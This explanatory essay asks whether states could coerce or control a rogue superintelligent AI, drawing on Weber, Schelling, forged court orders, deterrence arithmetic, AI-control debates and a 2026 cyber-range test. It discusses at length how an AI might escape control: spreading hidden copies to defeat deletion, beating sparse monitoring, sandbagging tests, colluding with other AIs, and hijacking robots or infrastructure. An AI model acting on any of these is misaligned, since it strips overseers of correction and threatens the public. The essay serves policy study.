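# Could governments control a superintelligent AI? Force, trusted communication and the limits of state power

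## What does a government's power to compel rest on?

Governments control people and organisations largely by compelling them, which they do by sending orders that officials and soldiers believe and carry out. According to one argument, an AI far more intelligent than any human could leave governments with no target they could threaten or destroy, and could make electronic orders impossible to trust.

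The argument relies on the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state. Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines a state by its means rather than its aims, as a group of people that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over a particular territory. Muggers and gangs also use force, so the state's monopoly is on the right to use it. A security guard may hold a shoplifter, but only because the law permits it. Weber added that force is not a government's normal or only tool, but it is the one specific to states, and a state's claim to the monopoly has to succeed in practice. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith explains that if a private militia could beat the state in a fight, the state could no longer make laws or keep the public safe.

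Weber thought people obey partly because they accept authority as legitimate, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or belief in the validity of legal rules. But rulers also need a staff and control of the equipment it uses. Pay and social standing tie officials to the ruler, and Weber thought the fear of losing them ultimately held the staff together. He believed civil servants should carry out an order conscientiously even when they think it wrong and have said so. Without that discipline, in his view, the whole apparatus would collapse.

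When an official sets aside her own opinion of an order, the main thing she has left to check is whether it really came from someone entitled to give it. This check matters more when the staff is more disciplined, though Weber had little reason to dwell on it.

### Taking and threatening

In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of coercion to this book. A state uses brute force when it takes what it wants or disables whatever is in the way, which requires only enough strength. Schelling observed in the opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that forcible action works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. With coercion, the state threatens harm so that the opponent gives way to avoid it, which requires an opponent who can feel pain or has something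 to lose.

For a threat to work, whoever makes it also has to know what the opponent values. The opponent has to understand which behaviour will bring on the harm and believe that complying will avert it, because someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to cooperate. The two sides' interests can't be wholly opposed, or no bargain is possible. A threat is therefore a message, and it fails if the opponent never receives it or doesn't believe it.

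Prison uses force both to confine criminals and to deter crime. Schelling wrote that success at confinement means getting many criminals behind bars, while success at deterrence means having to lock up very few. Governments rely on deterrence for most purposes because most of what they want requires people to do something, and "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". For example, police can put a man in a cell by force alone, but he has to cooperate to file an honest tax return.

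Schelling used a road junction to illustrate the limits of threats. A driver who edges forward threatens a collision and hopes that the other driver values his car or his limbs. "The threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle," Schelling wrote. Physical force could still work, since a bulldozer could push the vehicle aside.

One act can also be coercion to one party and brute force to another. The bombs that fell on London in 1940 might have frightened residents into fleeing. Churchill's government was not going to yield over a few casualties, but the bombs reduced efficiency by making people late for work or afraid to go. Similarly, a threat of prison could coerce a data centre technician into walking out, while the AI running on the machines there would just lose capacity.

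### From a court order to an aircraft

An airline's unpaid debt shows how law, orders and force work together. An Austrian court ordered Ryanair to pay a passenger €355 in compensation for a delayed flight, plus interest and costs, for a total of €890 (Majorca Daily Bulletin, 2026). Ryanair ignored the order. On 9 March 2026, a bailiff boarded a Ryanair Boeing 737 at Linz airport shortly before it was due to leave for London (The Irish Times, *Bailiffs board Ryanair plane after airline refuses to pay compensation to passenger*, 2026). The crew could not settle the debt, so the bailiff fixed a seizure sticker to the cabin, which gave the court legal control of the aircraft, including the option of selling it. The plane then took off on schedule.

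| Link in the chain | What happened | Who had to believe what |
|---|---|---|
| Law to order | The court ordered Ryanair to pay | Ryanair, that the order was genuine and the court would enforce it |
| Order to official | The district court in Traun instructed a bailiff | The bailiff, that the instruction came from the court |
| Official to target | Airport staff accompanied the bailiff to the aircraft | The staff, that this was a bailiff on court business |
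| Seizure | The bailiff put up the sticker | The crew, the airline and any later buyer, that the sticker had legal effect |
| Call for force | Nobody resisted, so the bailiff needed no police | The police, had the bailiff called them, that the request was lawful |
| Force itself | It never came to this | Nobody |

An officer can pull somebody out of a doorway whatever that person believes, but every earlier step in enforcement is a message. It works because the people who receive it believe it is real and expect force if they ignore it. Without the prospect of force, the earlier steps would be requests. Ben Thompson makes a similar argument about international law in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He says that states' relative ability to project force and coerce one another settles matters between them, and that this ability does not come from lawyers and judges.

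The Linz case also shows that the chain can be slow. Ryanair told reporters that none of its aircraft had been seized, but a court spokesperson said in The Independent's *Bailiffs board Ryanair plane after passenger compensation dispute* (2026) that the court had seized the plane, left it in Ryanair's custody and so far received no money. An earlier British case ended in payment. Wizz Air did not respond when a passenger took it to the small claims court over the cost of replacement flights, and it did not pay after losing by default. According to the consumer organisation Which?, bailiffs then visited the airline at Luton Airport, and it handed over more than £4,500. The bailiffs did not have to take anything away, because their visit made the threat believable.

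People who carry out a government's orders may also carry out a forged order if they believe it is real. In 2013 a Florida prison released two men serving life sentences for murder, without force or disloyal guards, because the paperwork looked right. The documents included a fake motion from a prosecutor and a judge's forged signature. Guards saw one man onto a bus and let the other leave with relatives, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Two convicted killers released in Florida with forged documents*. The forged papers had got into the court files, and the clerk's office reportedly passed them to the prison authorities as a matter of routine, according to the ABA Journal's *7 prisoners may have used phony court papers in escape attempts*.

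This was a failure of authentication, which means establishing that a message comes from the person it names and that nobody has altered it. Florida's remedy was an independent check, which confirms a message by a route that does not share the weaknesses of the one it arrived on. Corrections1 reported that staff would have to send a copy of any order changing a sentence to the judge who had signed it, and release nobody until the judge confirmed it. This takes little effort when there are few orders and the judge is easy to reach, but it would be much harder for an army during a crisis.

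### Speaking in the state's name

In most countries people can telephone, write and publish without official permission, and much of the traffic runs over networks that private companies own. States therefore do not hold a literal monopoly on communication, even if they hold one on force.

Governments' monopoly on communication, as far as they have one, is on speaking in the state's name, which they do through authoritative channels. Military orders travel over command networks. Emergency broadcasts carry an authority that ordinary posts lack. Official identities, such as a judge's signature or a bailiff's credentials, let a stranger act for the state and expect others to cooperate. Governments also have some power over the networks themselves, and in some countries they can legally shut them down.

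One forged court order does not destroy it, just as one mugging does not destroy Weber's monopoly on force. It would be in danger if forgeries became so good or so common that officials could not tell them from genuine orders. Officials would then act on false orders, as in Florida, but they might also start to ignore genuine ones. Smith writes that AI agents could send military units fake warnings that they are under attack. A commander who has seen several of these may hesitate to act on a real one.

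A government's monopoly on force and its authoritative channels of communication depend on each other. People heed an official message partly because the state can back it with force, and the state can direct its force only because its own personnel heed official messages. An opponent who could break those channels could therefore undermine the state's power to compel without having more firepower than its army.

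### An AI outside anyone's control

A superintelligence here means an AI substantially better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy, persuasion and research. No system in public use meets this definition. A rogue AI is one that acts against the wishes of its developers, its users and the state, and resists being stopped. It doesn't have to be superintelligent, and a weak one might be easy to deal with.

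Loss of control is the more serious condition. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". It focuses on active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight, rather than the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their own control weakens.

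The active kind would require an AI with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer opportunities than a system with access to cloud computing, which might create new computing resources or copy out its own model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI). Several of the capabilities that Bengio and colleagues list could weaken a government's power to compel. An AI that can copy itself is harder to destroy, and one skilled at deception and persuasion can interfere with the messages that officials act on.

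An AI might try to escape control because a person instructs it to. The more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what the AI's developers or users intended. This can happen by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

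An AI that obeys no one would pose a different threat to a government than one that obeys a company or faction. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) describes both. If AI were misaligned, she writes, the systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. But she thinks the situation would be extremely precarious even without misalignment, because the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power.

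An AI that obeys a company or faction would not count as loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because somebody controls it, but the government may still have lost control. In Schelling's terms, a company gives the government someone to threaten, since it has executives whom police can arrest and assets that courts can seize. An AI that obeys no one offers no such obvious person to threaten. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) emphasizes that a company must first overcome its own government. However, officials may not be able to tell whether an AI obeys a company or faction, or no one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* of AI systems with secret loyalties that would be hard to detect.

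The *International AI Safety Report*'s February 2026 account of what AI can do is already out of date. It described agents that could reliably finish some half-hour programming tasks but went wrong on longer ones. Agents now often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In August, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework (reported in Bilge 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, for the campaign group ControlAI). By December, OpenAI had given that rating to two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler 2026), written at the end of October, begins from agents that had escaped sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), hacked companies and probed government websites. These incidents are still well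 short of overpowering a state. In a passage Steckler quotes, Cotra puts the seizure of hard power at a later point, when rogue agents have come to run an AI company and governments and militaries may depend fully on its systems. Steckler takes the incidents seriously but doubts that they lead to such a seizure.

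## Why might force fail against a far more intelligent opponent?

A government facing a rogue superintelligence would probably begin as the Austrian court began with Ryanair, by ordering somebody to do something and threatening consequences. The argument that this would fail has five steps:

1. A state controls people and organisations by coercion.
2. Coercion needs a target that the state can find and harm, and that will then prefer to comply.
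3. Coercion also needs agents, such as bailiffs and soldiers, who carry out the state's orders.
4. A superintelligence could remove each of these conditions.
5. So a state would be powerless against a superintelligence that resisted it.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Threats don't work on Schelling's unmanned vehicle, but a bulldozer can still push it aside. Similarly, a state might cut the power to an AI that it couldn't frighten. The argument also requires the premise that brute force would fail, either because the state couldn't reach everything it had to destroy or because the AI could hit back harder.

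"Powerless" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a state cannot coerce an AI or that the AI can defeat the state outright. Drug cartels and guerrillas have evaded states for decades without replacing them, and an AI could likewise be ungovernable without being able to defeat a state. To defeat one, it would need a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in capability large enough to overcome all opposition.

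### Where the argument comes from

Alan Turing predicted in a 1951 lecture that machines would eventually take control, though he didn't explain how governments would lose it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early, clear version of the argument in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the first superintelligence might be able to defeat any attempt to stop it by killing, persuading or blocking its opponents.

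Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called the abilities that might let an AI overcome human opposition "cognitive superpowers". As Holden Karnofsky summarised them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), an AI with these powers could do its own research on building better AI, hack software across the world, manipulate people, make a lot of money, and plan so well that nobody noticed a takeover attempt in time. It could also develop weapons that were quick and cheap to build yet able to overpower armies. Hacking and planning would help it hide, manipulation would turn the state's agents against the state, and the weapons would counter military force.

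Karnofsky thinks AI could be dangerous even without superhuman abilities. In his example, a company trains the first AI that can do whatever a person could do from a computer. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained this one could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

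The comparison makes the AIs look safer than they would be in one respect, because people on another planet are out of reach, whereas the copies would run on computers that somebody could switch off. Karnofsky admits that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects them to find servers safe from shutdown, for example by getting human allies to rent some. He also assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together, and he leaves to other essays the question of whether they would try.

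Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its conclusion. They argue that a state must use its power before anyone builds a superintelligence, because that power would not be enough afterwards.

Writers on rivalry between states often make a similar assumption about capability. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) describes how a small lead could grow quickly once one side had automated AI research. With a large enough lead, that side could interfere with its rivals' AI projects and build up a decisive economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. But a misaligned superintelligence could disempower both the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that anyone who wants to race for superintelligence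 because they assume it would bring decisive military advantage should, for the same reason, worry about losing control of it. A system that could defeat China's armed forces for the United States could probably defeat American forces too.

### When a threat is worth obeying

A simple condition shows what kind of target a state can deter. A target that weighs gains against losses will comply only if

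p × c > b

where p is the chance that the state punishes defiance, c is what the punishment would cost the target, and b is what the target gains by defying.

Suppose a company could save €10 million by ignoring a safety rule, but faces a €50 million penalty if caught. If it thinks the regulator has a 30% chance of catching it, the expected penalty is €15 million, which is more than it would save, so it complies. If it hides its records well enough to cut that chance to 10%, the expected penalty falls to €5 million and breaking the rule becomes profitable. The regulator can respond by raising the penalty above €100 million, hiring more inspectors, or threatening the directors with prison.

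Suppose an AI runs in one known data centre, values its continued operation at 100 and would gain 10 from defiance. If officials have a 90% chance of shutting it down, its expected loss from defiance is 90, so it should comply. But suppose the AI has already spread itself across 100 hidden copies, each worth 1 to it. Officials with a 90% chance of finding and deleting one copy threaten an expected loss of only 0.9. They would have to threaten 12 copies at once to raise the expected loss to 10.8, which is more than the AI would gain from defiance.

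Even that assumes, in the officials' favor, that each deletion does lasting harm. If any surviving copy can replace the lost ones, the AI loses only a little time and some computing capacity. Officials would then have to threaten nearly every copy, which is much harder.

The numbers also depend on what the AI values. Officials already know that a company wants money and that its directors want to stay out of prison. An AI might not mind being deleted as long as something else carried on with its goal. A state could still threaten the goal itself, but officials would first have to find out what it was. They would also find it hard to bluff, because the p in the formula is the AI's own estimate, and a superintelligence might know better than the officials how likely they were to succeed.

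As Schelling pointed out, a threat works only if compliance averts the harm, and many governments would presumably want to delete a rogue AI even if it surrendered. Suppose the AI in the single data centre faces a 90% chance of deletion if it resists and 85% if it surrenders. Surrendering reduces its expected loss from deletion by only 0.05 × 100, or 5, which is less than the 10 it gains from defiance. The government therefore has almost no leverage, even though the punishment is severe and it would probably succeed in inflicting it.

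It could get some back with an offer. If the AI believed that surrender would bring it something worth 8, the two inducements together would come to 13 and it should accept. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has considered this kind of bargain, in which people reward an AI for cooperating. The AI would have to want the reward, trust the promise and have no easier way of taking the same thing by force. An AI confident of taking over the world would have a very large b, which a government could hardly match. Carlsmith therefore thinks rewards would have to supplement other methods of control.

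The premise that coercion needs a target the state can find and harm holds up well, but the threats in these examples don't fail because of the AI's intelligence. A computer worm that has infected thousands of machines can't be threatened either, and it has no intelligence. Engineers use force against worms, deleting them and closing the security holes they came through. Unlike a worm, a superintelligence might notice this and change its methods faster than the engineers change theirs. But a superintelligence confined to one building could be easier to coerce than a much weaker system that had already spread.

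### Controlling a machine without threatening it

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to control advanced AI much as engineers control a dam, through the way they build it rather than through the coercion that states use on people. People can audit a system before they deploy it, monitor it so that they can step in when it misbehaves, and follow the ordinary security rule of giving a program access only to what it needs. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI this way, without first making sure that it has the right values, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

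The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) sets out the downsides of extraordinary restrictions on AI and discusses ways of making society more resilient instead. It doesn't claim that this removes all risk, and it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, agrees that such controls could work on AI near human level and that this would buy valuable time. But it argues that a hostile superintelligence would break assumptions that ordinary computer security relies on: that attackers won't devote a state's resources to one victim, and that they can't escape or overturn the legal order. An organisation up against a foreign intelligence service can't assume either, and it also has to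 worry about whether its own staff are working for the other side. The paper argues that with a capable enough AI, it matters a great deal whether the AI wants to defeat the controls.

This weakens the premise that states control things by coercion, at least as a claim about machines. If a state can control an AI by limiting what it can reach, it doesn't need its threats to work. The AI Futures Project's reply is about how long that control could last. Neither side has tested its view on a superintelligence, and success with weaker systems wouldn't settle what happens when an AI becomes much better at getting around the limits.

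### The law and the people who enforce it

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, makes a legal version of the argument. Licensing, liability and sanctions all "presume enforceability", because they depend on the state's ability to compel obedience. A superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it, or manipulate the people responsible for enforcement.

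Some lawyers have proposed making AI systems legal persons, as companies are, so that courts could hold them liable for harm. Chesterman replies that awarding damages against a machine that owns nothing would be an empty formality, which means c would be zero in the deterrence condition. A state could raise c by letting the AI own property, but that would give resources to the system it wanted to restrain. Chesterman also warns that developers could avoid blame by shifting it to their AI. He would keep responsibility with the people who make and use AI.

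Threatening the people who run an AI works as long as they can still control it. A court can, for example, make a developer switch off an AI by threatening prison. Once the AI has escaped, the court can still send the developer to prison, but even a willing developer may be unable to switch it off.

A state also needs its own people to see what is going on. Legislatures give powers to central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies, judge the results and take the powers back. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this depends on both sides having roughly comparable minds. A superintelligence might understand its overseers far better than they understood it. Rost assesses a superintelligence with limited official powers against six tests of good governance, including whether people could hold it to account and whether they could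 correct it or shut it down, and finds structural failures on four. Checks that normally work independently begin to fail together because they all depend on overseers understanding what the AI is doing.

Rost's superintelligence holds a post that people gave it, so not all of this applies to one that has escaped. An escaped AI has no official powers to abuse, but oversight would be harder because the AI would be hiding from the officials trying to follow it.

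The blogger Curtis Yarvin doubts that intelligence gives anyone much power over other people. He argues in Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence* that an AI can only send a person messages that the person will understand. A system administrator won't act on a message that looks like nonsense, and he will give more weight to an email from his boss than to a stray line in a log file. His own mind determines which messages could get him to act, so a more intelligent sender has no more of them to choose from.

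This is a good answer to the idea that an AI could take control of anyone with a single sentence, but a weaker one to the threat of forgery. The Florida prison released two murderers because the forged papers looked ordinary, and the administrator's trust in his boss's emails is a weakness if somebody else can send them. Yarvin mocks the idea that an AI would simply hack into the boss's account, but it is harder to dismiss now that AI agents have hacked companies. An AI also would not need to deceive everybody, since it could pay some people and avoid involving others.

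### Is intelligence the same as power?

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the inference that a superintelligent AI could defeat a state. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they write that AI's effects depend on power rather than intelligence, and they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the concept of superintelligence is slippery and has clouded people's reasoning. They would separate it into capability and power, and they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control.

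A superintelligence is by definition better than people at thinking, but it doesn't necessarily have a factory, a bank account or access to weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their example of an institution that resists change is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see how much this costs.

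The AI Futures Project first defends the idea of superintelligence itself. It borrows from a joke paper that uses the standard objections to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since size is also hard to define and could mean height, weight or volume. People can still say that a jumbo jet is bigger than a person. This answers the objection that intelligence is hard to define, but something can be very intelligent and still have no power.

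Their better reply is that people are already giving AI power. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals and courts, where new software spreads slowly because mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project thinks the least cautious users will determine how fast AI spreads, and it cares most about three groups of them: AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. If an institution connects an AI to its systems, the AI doesn't have to build similar power for itself.

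Intelligence is not the same as power, but this is reassuring only while people can take back the power they have given an AI. A government that can disconnect an AI still has power over it, even if the AI is more intelligent. Disconnecting it would be much harder if the government's offices and armed forces could no longer work without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests, two skills that an AI resisting a state would need. Chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation, but elections and wars involve a lot of chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor think good human teams already get close to the best possible forecasts.

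The AI Futures Project accepts that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, but sees no reason to think that limit is at the human level. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing forecasters and found a small group who beat the previous best. Teams of these forecasters later did better still, helped by better methods of combining predictions. At each stage, a sceptic could have assumed that the best forecasters so far had reached the limit.

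Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this misses their point. They never thought biology fixed human ability, because people become more capable as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools. An advance in AI could therefore help both sides. This is the most useful part of the exchange for a government, but it applies only if the government's AI is on the government's side.

Yarvin goes further and argues that the smartest people alive are already near the point where more intelligence brings little extra benefit. He borrows a puzzle from the physicist Richard Feynman about the length of the Emperor of China's nose, which nobody has seen. An AI could study portraits of the Emperor's relatives and make a better guess than any person could, but the Emperor's doctor could get a more accurate answer by measuring the nose with calipers. Yarvin says that intelligence finds patterns but can't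 make up for missing information.

But an AI might be able to learn the length of the nose from the doctor's notes. One of Yarvin's readers also pointed out how much clever people overlook. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in free software that millions of systems used, went unnoticed for years even though anyone could have looked for it. Mathematicians took thousands of years to come up with the logarithm. Returns to intelligence may well diminish, and a plan against a government could certainly fail for lack of information. But the argument about force only requires the AI to be better than the officials opposing it by enough to win.

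### How big a lead would be enough?

The Spanish conquest of Mexico has become a standard example of how a small lead can be decisive. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, recounts how Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer an empire of several million people, and succeeded in two years. The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, but the Aztecs could still kill them, and the Spaniards' gunpowder was limited. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have done the same. He credits the Spaniards' strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came mostly from experience.

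The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru bear on a state's power to compel obedience. In Mexico, Hernán Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and for a time ruled the capital through him. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro did much the same with 168 soldiers. In both cases, officials kept obeying orders that really did come from their ruler, so checking who had sent the orders wouldn't have helped. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him for acting without permission, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his own army.

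Critics, including the researcher Matthew Barnett, objected that disease explained much of the Spanish success. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and the Inca empire was suffering from plague and civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but after reading three long histories he said that his original claims had been right.

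His third case is better evidence against the disease theory than his change of mind is. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to take control of Indian Ocean trade for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and had seized the region's strategic ports by 1513. His enemies sometimes had more cannon, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he had more support from home than Cortés, and he wanted to hold ports rather than conquer empires.

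Cortés's reliance on local allies complicates the lesson for AI. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so around 99% of his army came from Mexico. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons for fighting. An AI that won in this way would need many human helpers, whom a state can find and threaten. Kokotajlo himself suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers somehow end up in charge. Cortés's allies met a somewhat similar outcome, since the Spaniards broke their treaties with them after the victory.

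Kokotajlo says that he isn't a historian and that these cases prove nothing about AI. They do show that an attacker doesn't need to start with more power than everyone else combined, if its opponents are divided and it is good at exploiting their divisions. They can't show that an AI would be as good at this as Cortés was, or that it could manage without soldiers of its own.

### Would it take another superintelligence to stop one?

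The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has worried about the lack of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, replies that people control more intelligent things all the time. States and large corporations can do things no individual could, and people have kept them working mostly for human benefit.

But as Bowkis points out, people have managed this by turning one powerful body against another, as when the European Union passes laws to restrain social media companies. Companies are also easier to restrain than a rogue AI because, as Chesterman notes, their decisions trace back to human agents and shareholders. The police can threaten these people, and any of them might decide to inform on the company.

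Carlsmith considers the hypothesis that only another superintelligent AI could stop a superintelligent AI from having a decisive strategic advantage. He finds it worryingly plausible but not obviously true. If it is true, a government would need superintelligent AIs of its own. That would create a new danger, because a group of AIs strong enough to stop a rogue one could themselves take over if they all agreed to cooperate.

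Carlsmith gives several reasons why people might not be able to control an AI on their own. The AI could come up with a plan that no human had thought of and so nobody had blocked, or one that no human would recognise until it was too late. People also can't check everything. Suppose reviewers check one action in every thousand, chosen at random, and an AI needs five actions to escape. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. If the AI needs a thousand actions, the reviewers have about a 63% chance of checking at least one. Even then, the check only helps if they understand what they are seeing and respond before the AI has finished.

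Still, the hypothesis could be false. A superintelligence needs chips and electricity, and people may be able to cut these off without outthinking it, especially if they act before it has secured its own supply. Large numbers of weaker AIs might also catch what human reviewers miss. Carlsmith is more hopeful about limiting what an AI can do when it is near or only somewhat above human level, but he is pessimistic about limiting a full superintelligence with help from only fairly weak AI.

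Bowkis favours setting AIs of similar ability against each other. In a method called debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling it convincingly. But the judge might not be able to follow the argument, and the AIs might collude. Cold Takes makes a similar objection to the suggestion that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. If AIs have more in common with one another than with people, and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with those of humans.

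AIs might also find it hard to coordinate. Those with different goals would have to trust each other to share the winnings, and a government could try to split them by offering one a better deal. But they might not need to cooperate very well. Kokotajlo observes that Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards while conquering Peru, and the Incas still lost. Before relying on one AI to police another, a government would want to test whether the two would work together against it. Carlsmith warns that a hostile AI could deliberately do badly in tests to hide its capabilities.

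## How could an AI with no army gain the use of force?

Unlike Cortés, an escaped AI would have no soldiers, so it would have to take over machines that people had built or get people to act for it. It might not need to escape if a military already depended on it for defence.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon considered the most extreme use an AI could make of force. They wrote it for RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, and tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being. They asked only whether it could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. According to Vermeer's account in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, it would need four things:

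- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons or the plants that make chemicals
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it, since finishing the job would take more work after society had begun to collapse

The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four. Vermeer still thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that had them, perhaps by accident.

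Defeating a government would take much less than killing everyone. The RAND team found that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, but the governments it hit might not. An AI could also try to get officials out of its way without intending to kill anyone. It could keep people working for it, as conquerors usually have, so it would not have to manage without them straight away. It would still need control over physical systems, and either human help or a good deal of secrecy.

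Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step of such a scenario needs separate evidence. For example, an AI that breaks into a computer network has shown that it can do so, but not that the network gives access to a weapon, that no one would notice in time, or that people couldn't repair the damage.

### Hijacking weapons and infrastructure

An AI can hijack a weapon only if the weapon accepts commands over a network. The AI must then get into that network and send commands the weapon will carry out, all before the owners notice and cut the connection.

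The number of machines that somebody could hijack is growing. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI could one day control the world's self-driving cars, drones and robots. By its projections, these machines far outnumber the US federal workforce, civilian and military. Its main concern is robots that can move around freely, handle objects and run an AI on their own hardware. Many such robots might share one flaw, so a single hack or software update could give an attacker control of all of them at once.

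In the worst case Vermeer and colleagues describe, a hostile state or a misaligned AI sends hijacked vehicles and drones against a major port complex and disrupts a third of America's container shipping capacity. People would stop trusting robots, and if robots had already taken over the repair work, there might be too few trained people left to do it. Vermeer and colleagues think existing security practices could reduce these risks if manufacturers applied them properly. They would also favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones, but they see few ways to restrict what robots can do without some economic cost.

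Governments mostly get their way by threatening harm, and an AI could do the same. It would not need to occupy a capital city, which a fleet of delivery robots could hardly do. If it controlled a city's electricity supply, it could use blackouts to back its demands. Under Schelling's conditions, the AI would still have to convince officials that it could carry out the threat and that giving in would end the harm. It would also have to avoid cutting off power to its own computers.

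### The December 2026 break-in test

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published evidence about the break-in step. It had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike an earlier test network, this one had no deliberately planted way in.

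The institute tested three OpenAI models. Each began on a computer that could reach the network but had no account on the company's systems. The institute told the models to gain administrator control of the research division and gave them no further guidance.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
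| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. AISI's chief executive said he and his colleagues had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer.

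The test conditions helped the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of the main Windows security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines outside, which AISI had not intended.

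On the other hand, AISI thought a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. The budget would be easy to increase. A thousand attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $168,000 at its median cost per attempt, which is very little for a state and might be affordable for an AI that had earned or stolen some money.

The absence of defenders is the most important of these conditions for an AI trying to take over weapons. On a monitored network, the AI would have to go unnoticed for fifteen hours, which is a long time. AISI had made the same point about its test of Mythos Preview, in which the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

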